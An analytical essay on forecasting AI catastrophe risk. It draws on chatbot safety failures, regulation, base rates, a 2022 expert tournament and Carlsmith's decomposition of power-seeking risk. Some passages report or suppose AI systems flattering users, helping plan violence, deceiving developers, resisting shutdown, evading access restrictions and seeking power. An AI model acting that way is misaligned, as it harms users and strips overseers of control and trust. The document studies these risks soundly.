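| Main cause | Differences between companies | When a company tries harder | Where failures appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable training | Small, because methods are similar | Partial improvement | In situations unlike those in training |
| Too little effort | Large | Rapid improvement | Wherever staff didn't test or ignored warnings |
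| Design for engagement | Large between companions and work tools | Little change unless the company accepts less use | In warm, agreeable products that people use for hours |

Chatbots differ a great deal. In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a test of whether ten popular chatbots would help plan a violent attack. According to The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*, the chatbots helped in about 80% of 720 responses, and only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI typically refused. Material on the European website Better Internet for Kids (2026) treats Claude's result as proof that guardrails are technically possible. The result is good evidence that several companies could have done better with existing methods. But a chatbot that typically refuses may still sometimes fail, and a request for help with an attack is probably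 easier to recognise than despair that emerges over weeks.

Grok's images may not have been a failure of control at first. The New Republic cites a *Washington Post* investigation which reported that xAI had embraced sexualised material in a push for relevance and ignored internal warnings about the risks. If so, Chicago Policy Review overestimated the company's motive to prevent the images, and its argument would have to rest on whatever Grok kept producing after xAI really tried to stop it.

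In another case, the software worked and people made the disputed decision. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged a Canadian teenager's conversations with ChatGPT about weapons. Staff discussed alerting the police and decided against it. The following February, she killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI says the conversations hadn't indicated imminent planning, which was its threshold for contacting the police. Better training might have changed how the model responded to her, but it would not have changed that threshold.

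The incentive to keep users engaged is also well documented. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI denies that it aims to hold people's attention, but says it looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. The same month, it released GPT-5, which had a cooler tone than the previous model. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) recounts that users protested and OpenAI partly restored the older model within 24 hours. Yet in April OpenAI had said that the older model's personality had become too sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too readily. The flattery was therefore partly a side effect of training that the company hadn't wanted, and many customers liked it.

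Character.AI's history also makes it hard to accept that companies had "every incentive" to prevent harm, because the biggest rewards came before the penalties. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought the founders back to Google, and Garcia sued a few weeks later. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal and regulatory difficulties, among others.

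The best evidence for Miller's own explanation comes from OpenAI, which wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violated its safeguards. Lack of effort alone doesn't explain this pattern well, since OpenAI had trained the model to give the right response and it did so at first. But OpenAI could have tested long conversations more thoroughly before release, and an engaging product makes long conversations more common, so all three explanations could be partly true of the same failure.

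OpenAI then tried harder, and its results improved quickly, which suggests that it could have prevented many earlier failures. According to OpenAI, GPT-5's August version responded acceptably in 77% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the October version did so in 91%. On similar tests about psychosis and mania, the acceptable share rose from 27% to 92%.

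These figures deserve some caution because OpenAI defined the acceptable responses, trained the model to give them and scored the results. Outside clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o saw a smaller gain, with 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm and 39% fewer in other mental health emergencies. The clinicians disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of the responses, so part of the difficulty is that experts don't always know what the chatbot should say.

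Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by another 50%. It gave no starting figure. If the 50% refers to the share of responses that were safe, that share was at most two-thirds before the update, since a higher share would have risen above 100%. The tests were deliberately hard, so real conversations presumably went wrong much less often. Still, OpenAI was finding many failures after several rounds of work to prevent them.

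Miller is therefore right that negligence isn't the whole explanation, but he overstates how much the companies wanted to succeed and how hard they tried. Neglect may be no more reassuring to a forecaster than technical difficulty. If a careful company can make a much safer chatbot, the danger from later systems may depend mostly on the least careful company able to build them.

### From chatbots to more capable systems

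Miller writes that the flaws behind Setzer's death could also cause a catastrophe for civilisation. Some of these flaws also appear in agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained to remember them followed them for longer. Developers also still have to use a limited set of tests to judge how a system will behave in situations they didn't foresee.

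Killing a tenth of the world's people would require a system able to do something like design a pathogen or take control of weapons. A chatbot's failure to comfort a distressed teenager is not evidence of either ability, so it doesn't show that AI could cause harm on that scale.

The chatbots in these cases gave bad responses to vulnerable people, but no one has shown that they had a harmful aim of their own. In many scenarios of catastrophe, an AI system works persistently toward a goal that its developers don't want and hides what it is doing. A company could eliminate the chatbots' bad responses entirely and still not know whether a future agent would deceive it.

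But an AI doesn't have to intend a catastrophe to help cause one. Someone who wants to kill huge numbers of people might need only a system that helps when it should refuse. The test of ten chatbots is some evidence of whether systems would give such help, although help with finding a campus map is very different from help with a biological weapon. OpenAI says it may explore whether its methods for detecting danger across a long conversation could also help with biology and cybersecurity.

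The chance to correct mistakes is another large difference. OpenAI could retrain ChatGPT after reports of harm, and Character.AI could stop under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, as it did in late 2025. A safeguard that works in 99.9% of a million conversations still fails 1,000 times, and each failure gives the company something to study. A system that could cause a global catastrophe would need a far lower failure rate. If it carried out 10,000 tasks, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be:

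1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

A chatbot is in some ways harder to control than a more powerful agent, though Miller's argument also assumes the opposite. Hundreds of millions of strangers use ChatGPT, some try to trick it, and the same question may come from a novelist or from someone in danger. A company could give a more powerful agent to only a few trusted users and monitor everything it does. Character.AI's decision about under-18s likewise protected those users by restricting access, without making the model any more reliable. But restricting access costs a company money, and a sufficiently capable agent might find ways around the restrictions.

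More capable models may also make some failures less common, since they can detect warning signs that older models missed. GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o is consistent with this, although OpenAI also trained GPT-5 specifically for these situations.

In the running example, the mere existence of chatbot failures is weak evidence of a coming AI catastrophe because new products often fail at first. Suppose a forecaster would have expected such failures by 2026 in 95% of worlds heading for an AI catastrophe and in 85% of other worlds. The likelihood ratio is about 1.12, which raises a 2% forecast to 2.2%.

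She learns more from whether the failures persist despite serious efforts to fix them. Suppose they persist in 60% of the doomed worlds and 30% of the safe ones. Persistent failures would raise her forecast from 2% to about 3.9%, while a rapid decline would lower it to about 1.2%. OpenAI's figures suggest a decline, but she should want outside researchers to confirm them before she changes her forecast much.

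### Whether governments will fail again

People also cite harm to children to argue that governments will fail to control AI because they failed to control social media. The New Republic describes regulators who left Facebook alone for a decade, and warns of the same mistakes with much worse consequences. This argument is about institutions, so it could be correct even if engineers learned to control AI perfectly.

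Governments responded to social media, but very slowly. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and dozens of states sued its parent company, Meta, in 2023. Ortutay (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 for designing addictive features, and that a New Mexico jury found that Meta had harmed children's mental health and safety. In August, Meta agreed to pay states and territories about $18 billion. The terms include a two-hour daily limit for most teenage users and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

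Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the main settlement still needed a court's approval when the states announced it. Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, complained that the settlement didn't go as far as what his state had already won. Even a successful settlement would come too late for people who were teenagers in 2015.

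Lawmakers have acted much sooner on chatbots. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch. California's Senate Bill 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to adopt protocols against self-harm content, took effect in January 2026. The next month, Britain's prime minister announced new powers over AI-generated content as part of a crackdown meant to protect children from chatbots (Influence, 2026).

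Experience with social media seems to have helped. Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of the states' claims against OpenAI echo those against Meta. AI companies may also find it harder to avoid blame than social media companies, which have long argued that they only carry what other people write. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that this defence is weaker for a company that shapes its chatbot's voice.

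The evidence so far is therefore against the prediction that governments will repeat their failure over social media when it comes to chatbots and children. But success there may not extend to catastrophic risk. Families who have lost a child can sue, and politicians of every party want to be seen protecting children. Nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a law passed in response to one would be too late. The long delay over social media was also common knowledge before 2026, so experts probably took it into account in their recent forecasts of AI catastrophe.

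Laws aimed at the most powerful AI systems are more relevant to the running example. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. It applies before a disaster, but it doesn't let the state block a release. The federal framework that the White House published in March 2026 contains only voluntary recommendations, and President Trump has tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws.

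Miller gives an example of how weak voluntary promises can be. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies promised to give government safety institutes access to new models before release. In his account, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave Britain's AI Security Institute access only afterwards. Sixty members of Parliament called this a dangerous precedent, while Google insisted that it had kept its commitments. Miller adds that neither Britain nor the United States had a law requiring a company to halt a release if government testers found a serious danger.

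## Choosing base rates for an event without precedent

The 2% prior in the earlier calculations was only an illustration. A real forecast needs a prior with some reason behind it, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. Pandemics are an easier case to start with, because they have killed huge numbers of people often enough to give a base rate.

### Pandemics

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's people within five years at some point before the end of 2100. Astral Codex Ten puts the historical chance of this at about 25% per century. The forecasters had only 78 years left, so they had to convert the figure. A 25% chance of at least one such pandemic in a century is a 75% chance of none. If the danger is the same every year, the chance of none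 in 78 years is 0.75 to the power of 0.78, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.75^0.78 ≈ 20%

Taking 78% of 25% gives almost the same answer, 19.5%, but this shortcut fails for frequent events. If the chance were 90% per century, it would give 70% instead of the correct 83%.

Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with the institute, reports that most teams started from an annual rate of 0.3% or 0.35%, which is roughly 20–24% by 2100. They then adjusted it because vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance should make mass deaths rarer than they used to be, while travel and ageing populations should make them more common. One team pointed out that many of the worst epidemics struck people who had never been exposed to the pathogen, as when smallpox reached the Americas, and that few populations are now so isolated. The adjustments cut the base rate by more than half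 for the median expert, to 8%, and by four-fifths for the median superforecaster, to 4%.

Even the base rate took some judgement. Counting from 1900 gives one pandemic of this size, the influenza of 1918, while counting from 1920 gives none. The threshold matters just as much. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history killed a tenth of humanity within five years. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth, but over decades. At the running example's threshold, then, the count may be zero even for plagues.

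### When the count is zero

The tournament's forecasters had the same difficulty with biological weapons. According to Williams, they disagreed about whether to count only successful attacks or also attempts, suspected attacks and cases where someone would have used such a weapon if they could have obtained one. Most counted only events that would have made the answer to a question yes, and for most questions there were no such events.

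A count of zero doesn't make the probability zero. Suppose an airline opens a new route and the first 20 flights all leave on time. The traveller would be foolish to conclude that the next one can't be late. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula for such cases in the eighteenth century, now called the rule of succession:

probability next time = (times it has happened + 1) ÷ (number of trials + 2)

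For the new route this gives 1 ÷ 22, or about 4.5%.

The rule follows from assuming that, before the first flight, every chance of delay between 0% and 100% was equally plausible. The unknown chance is then like a mark placed at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each flight is another random point, and the flight is late if its point lands to the left of the mark. After 20 punctual flights, all 20 points lie to the right, so the mark is the leftmost of 21 points. These points divide the line into 22 gaps, and the next flight's point is equally likely to fall into any of them. Only one gap is to the left of the mark, so the chance that the next flight is late is 1 in 22.

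Laplace used the rule of succession to calculate the odds that the sun would rise the next day, given 5,000 years of sunrises, and got 1,826,214 to 1. The rule is meant for someone who knows only the past record, and Laplace added that anyone who understood why the sun rises would be far more confident.

It also needs a decision about what counts as a trial, and for AI that decision determines the answer. For an event that has not occurred in n years, the rule gives this chance of at least one occurrence in the next m years:

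m ÷ (n + m + 1)

The deadline in the running example is 24 years away. If a forecaster applies Laplace's rule of succession and counts from 1956, when the field of AI got its name, she has 70 years without a catastrophe and gets 24 ÷ 95, or about 25%. If she counts from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, she has four years and gets 83%. If she counts all of the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed, she gets 0.012%. None of these is a sensible forecast. The AI systems of 1970 couldn't have caused a catastrophe, so that year barely counts as a trial. The rule also assumes that a 90% annual risk was initially as plausible as a 0.1% risk, which inflates the answer when the record is short. It is more useful as a reason not to put the probability at zero just because no catastrophe has happened yet.

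### Natural and technological risks

The long human record does limit one kind of danger. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked how high the annual risk of extinction from natural causes could be, given that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would be:

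e^(−200,000 ÷ 87,000) ≈ 10%

If the annual risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of humanity surviving as long as it has would be less than one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues concluded that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000, which comes to less than 0.1% by 2100. People can only do this calculation in a world where people survived, but they judged that this was unlikely to affect the bound much. They also found the result consistent with how long related species lasted and how often mass extinctions occur.

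They warn that the record offers no such guarantee about dangers our ancestors didn't face, such as nuclear or biological war. Asteroids and volcanoes threatened people throughout those 200,000 years, so each year of survival is evidence about the risk they pose. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years, and AI systems that can carry out long tasks on their own for only a few. Somebody who argues that humanity will survive AI because it has always survived is relying on nearly 200,000 years before AI existed.

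The bound also applies only to extinction. A plague or eruption that killed a tenth of humanity would not change the record of our species' survival.

### Reference classes for AI

If the years of human history are poor trials, a forecaster can instead count, for example, earlier technologies that looked dangerous. None of them has wiped out humanity, so the estimate again depends on a rule for zero counts. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses a variant of Laplace's rule that adds 0.5 to the number of occurrences and 1 to the number of trials. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Its estimates of the chance that a threatening invention causes extinction within 50 years range from 0.61% to 6.3%. Under that rule, the low estimate corresponds to about 81 past inventions that did not cause extinction, and the high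 estimate to about seven.

The tenfold gap comes entirely from how many inventions are counted as threatening, since none caused extinction in either case. A strict definition leaves few cases, which can't rule out much. If each of seven inventions had a 48% chance of causing extinction, all seven would still prove harmless about one time in 100. Freitas-Groff says that these estimates depend heavily on the prior and that his choice of inventions is subjective.

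Sceptics' favourite reference class is failed predictions of doom. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and they didn't. Every prediction of human extinction has failed too, but nobody would be alive to record a success. That problem matters less for the running example, since a catastrophe that killed 800 million people would leave more than seven billion to record it. The record of failure is therefore evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds. If 100 people had each predicted a catastrophe of this size and all had been wrong, Laplace's rule would still give the next prediction a chance of 1 in 102, about 1%. The class also mixes prophets who worked from scripture with scientists who worked from data, and a forecaster who separates them has fewer cases of each.

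Pessimists prefer to compare AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Freitas-Groff notes that about half of all megafauna species, the largest land animals, went extinct shortly after humans reached them, which suggests a base rate of 50% for humans alone. Humans are one of eight great ape species, however, and as far as he knows the other seven have driven nothing to extinction, so the average for great apes is 6.25%. For all 450 or so primates, it is 0.11%. He cites Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees.

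The causes may differ as well. People killed animals by hunting them, taking over their land and carrying disease, and software can't carry disease in the same way. Freitas-Groff replies that these are all instances of one species expanding without regard for its neighbours, which is what many people fear from AI. He isn't sure which way the comparison errs. Absolute intelligence might matter as well as relative intelligence, which would make AI more dangerous than the reference class suggests. But AI could also be less dangerous because people design it, whereas mammoths had no part in designing people.

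The displacement of one human group by another is a closer match in some ways, because both sides could plan, bargain and fight back. Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe, though researchers still argue about the cause. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* (Koch et al., 2019) estimates that about 56 million indigenous Americans had died by 1600, roughly a tenth of the world's population. This is perhaps the nearest thing on record to the catastrophe in the running example, except that it took a century. Disease caused most of the deaths, and Europeans didn't understand how it spread. People also remember the encounters that ended in ruin better than the many that ended in trade, tribute or intermarriage, and some weaker states, such as Siam, kept their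 independence. A base rate from this class has to include those cases too. Forecasters would then have to decide whether AI systems resemble an invading society at all, since at present their makers own them and can switch them off.

### How the choice drives the answer

Freitas-Groff collected dozens of estimates of this sort and averaged them within each class. His figures for human extinction within 50 years are:

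| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Incidents with existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| A much more capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, and one large estimate can dominate it. The geometric mean multiplies the estimates together and takes a root (he applies it to odds), so very small estimates count for much more. His overall average across the classes is about 3.8% with the arithmetic mean and 0.03% with the geometric mean. The choice of mean can therefore change the forecast by a factor of more than 100, even if the classes and weights stay the same.

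Weights matter about as much. Suppose she uses only the arithmetic means of the first and last classes. With 90% of the weight on other alleged threats, she gets 0.9 × 0.005% + 0.1 × 6.7%, or about 0.7%. If she reverses the weights, she gets 6%. Her answer depends almost entirely on how seriously she takes the comparison with a more capable species, so she should spend her time on that comparison rather than on refining the asteroid figures.

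Freitas-Groff concludes that priors for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are combined. He calls the exercise rough and encourages people to adjust the numbers. He considers what superhuman AI might do in its first ten or 50 years, so anyone who doubts that it will exist soon should use a lower prior. The prior should be higher for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because that is easier than killing everyone.

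Although the range is wide, most of the classes don't support odds of extinction above 50%, and the few that do depend on choices like counting only humans as the more capable species. Base rates therefore give little support to the word "probably" in the running example, but they don't justify complacency either, since 1 in 10,000 is the bottom of the range.

For the separate question about humanity's loss of power, Freitas-Groff estimates what share of the resources now available to people would come under AI control. He looks at measures such as the share of wealth that governments and corporations hold. His averages are between 16% and 26%, far above his averages for extinction. But these are shares of resources, not probabilities of catastrophe, and a world in which AI systems ran a fifth of the economy could be a good one.

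### The tournament of 2022

Forecasters can also start from other people's judgement. The pandemic forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the organisers about how the tournament worked.

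Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Some questions would not be resolved until as late as 2100, too late to award prizes based on the outcomes, so for these the organisers rewarded people who accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts.

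Hadshar, in another post written with the institute, gives these median forecasts for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Catastrophe had the same 10% threshold as in the running example, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people remained. After months of argument, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 about seven times as high as the superforecasters. To conclude that a catastrophe will "probably" happen, someone who starts from 0.73% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 136, compared with 19 for someone who starts from 5%.

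Participants who gave low numbers mostly doubted that an AI could carry out the killing. They pointed to the logistics, the millions of people in remote places whom an AI would have little reason to hunt down, and the armies that would fight back. They also expected governments to regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems, and noted that AI researchers had long promised too much. Those who gave high numbers answered that an AI could use many methods, including engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, and might only have to succeed once. They thought AI systems might resist being shut down, and that people would hand over control because it was efficient.

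Astral Codex Ten observes that the two groups agreed where there was clear past data, such as on global warming and declarations of health emergencies, and disagreed about things that had never happened. This would explain much of their disagreement, but the pattern isn't perfect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the groups were closest on the risk of nuclear war, although there has never been a global nuclear war. It also reports that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so general pessimism may again explain part of the gap.

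Both sets of medians are imperfect measures of what informed people think. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took the risk from AI more seriously than most, said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Only 30 AI experts answered the question about catastrophe.

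People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's employees thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, which is likely, but nobody had tested it. Karger says most research on eliciting forecasts uses questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

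Hadshar reports that the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts. This would support the superforecasters' lower estimates if people who predict opinions well also predict events well. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also beat experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another.

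### What the later scoring changed

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
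|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results aren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models explains all of them. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but a fairer ratio might be around two or four to 1.

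Over all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps the experts expected technology in general to move fast, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen.

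The superforecasters' own answers give some idea of how far their mistake about AI progress should raise their estimate of the risk. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the experts it rose from 2% to 6%. Even assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median was therefore lower than the experts' median without that assumption. Most of the gap concerned what powerful AI would do, and scores on mathematics tests are poor evidence about that.

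The timing of AI matters more for a deadline of 2050. The superforecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. If AI arrives decades earlier than they assumed, some of the risk they expected after 2050 would come before it. Moving all of that risk forward would raise their 2050 figure to about 2.1%, still less than half the experts' figure. The total risk might also rise, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, but we can't estimate by how much from the tournament's questions.

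The institute also found that people's accuracy on the resolved questions had close to zero correlation with their views of the long-run risks. It would therefore be a mistake to discard the superforecasters' low estimates because they misjudged a mathematics contest, or to defer to them because of their record on elections and gold prices. Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with unprecedented events. More of the questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, who proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, will have declared by then that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

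### The objection that no reference class exists

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use such numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued 2026), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a reliable theory, or appeal to subjective judgement, and that none of these works for existential risk from AI.

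They argue against induction because past cases help only to the extent that they came from the same sort of process as the event being forecast. A coin's past tosses are an excellent guide. An insurer's estimates of car accident risk might differ by 20% depending on the data it uses, which is good enough to set a price. Geopolitical events are harder to forecast this way, and extinction from AI is harder still. They mention animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes that people have tried, and say that none shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Deduction fails because there is no theory to deduce from. Asteroids are an exception, since physics can supplement the sparse record of impacts.

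Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, is more hopeful about finding base rates for unusual events. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this may work for Greece and that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they argue that AI is far past the point where the method stops being useful.

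Critics are right that these estimates are imprecise. A legislature can't use a method that gives anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 to determine whether the risk is 1% or 3%, and anyone who quotes one figure without the full range is misleading people. The critics' political argument is also strong. If a government wants to restrict the open release of AI models, the companies that lose money are entitled to a better explanation than "a panel said 5%".

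A government that declines to use a number still has to decide what to do, and its decision will imply that the risk is either large enough to act on or small enough to leave alone. Karger makes this point about policy debates, where people rely on forecasts without stating them. If they wrote down their probabilities, others could at least see where they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that a government can explain its reasons without a number, as it does when it ignores the possibility of an alien invasion. That works when nearly everyone agrees that a risk is negligible, but experts don't agree about AI. The objection to using a number also counts equally against someone who calls the risk negligible because it has no precedent.

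Freitas-Groff discusses a related complaint, that each side will pick the reference class it likes, which he calls "reference-class tennis". He thinks this is less damning than it sounds, because some classes are more plausible than others and the exercise shows which comparison a person must believe to reach a high or a low number. He also thinks that a reference class should begin a discussion, and that specific arguments should then move the estimate. This is a good reply to the claim that reference classes are worthless, but he concedes that they can't settle whether people would lose control of a superintelligent AI, so a forecaster has to look for direct evidence about that.

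Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as such. Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's other projects, and they say that forecasts of AI risk may help companies and other private decision-makers. Someone who wants a forecast for her own use can take their objection seriously by not relying on a single prior. She might start with both the superforecasters' 0.73% and the experts' 5%, and update each only on evidence that has appeared since 2022. If that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, her two forecasts become 2.2% and 13.6%. She still doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but both are well below the probability implied by saying that AI will "probably" end in catastrophe.

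## Gathering evidence about how a catastrophe would happen

Once a forecaster has chosen her starting probabilities, such as the superforecasters' 0.73% and the experts' 5%, she needs evidence about how a catastrophe would happen. "Things are getting worse" is too vague to test, so she has to replace it with testable claims about separate steps. For example, "Nobody cares about safety any more" might become "AI companies will release systems that have failed their own safety tests". She can learn a good deal about that claim from test results and release decisions, but very little from surveys of public morals.

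### Carlsmith's six claims

The best-known example of this approach is Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at a skill that brings power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems can also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to account for what they would gain from power over people.

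Carlsmith divided the claim that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six smaller claims. He gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
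| Some of those in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The answer is therefore about 5%. Carlsmith first published these figures in 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith thought the systems would probably be feasible by 2070, though forecasts of AI progress vary widely. Companies would want them because a system that can plan is useful for many kinds of work, but simpler tools might do it well enough. He was less sure how hard it would be to make them safe. Developers reward behaviour they can observe, so a system may learn an aim that matches theirs during training but differs later. More power helps with almost any aim. But researchers may solve this problem in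 time, and developers can limit what a system is able to do.

Unsafe systems would do little harm if nobody used them, but companies may release them because competition leads them to take risks, or because the systems behave well until after release. A trillion dollars of damage would alarm people, who might then regain control, so Carlsmith put the chance that they would fail at only 40%. He also gave a 5% chance that humans losing power would not be a catastrophe.

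Social conditions mainly affect whether companies take chances and whether people regain control. If public distrust slowed governments enough to raise the chance of failing to regain control from 40% to 50%, the final figure would rise from 5.1% to 6.4%. A forecaster can investigate this slowing by looking at how quickly governments react to smaller AI accidents, which is much easier than investigating a general claim about decline.

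She can't use Carlsmith's result directly because the running example has an earlier deadline, counts deaths instead of lost power, and includes deliberate misuse of AI. She would need to rewrite the last two claims and add a separate set of steps for misuse.

### Whether more steps make the answer too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI, thinks that splitting a forecast into many stages tends to make the resulting probability too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump an overall chance of about 2%, but he won the nomination.

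Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but Silver's estimate was flawed. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. Similarly, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, the world would probably be worse at controlling them than we now think. An estimate of the chance of then failing to regain control should take that into account.

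People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If six steps each have a 95% chance, the chance of all six is about 74%, but someone who cautiously writes 80% for each gets 26%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought its estimate was far too low and put his own above 75%.

Multiplying the probabilities is still correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The errors are in the estimates, and one way to look for them is to estimate the probability of several steps together. Carlsmith's 65% and 40% imply a 26% chance that unsafe systems do enormous damage and then leave humanity without power. If he would have said 50% when asked about both steps at once, at least one of the three figures must be wrong. A forecaster can also list the steps that would have to go right for humanity to stay safe.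 If she is too reluctant to give those steps high probabilities, safety will look too unlikely. If the two lists give very different probabilities of catastrophe, she can't yet trust either.

A low product for one route is also only part of the total risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% through power-seeking AI, 0.6% through terrorism and 0.4% through an AI-assisted war, and the routes don't overlap, the total is 2%.

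### A model with numbers

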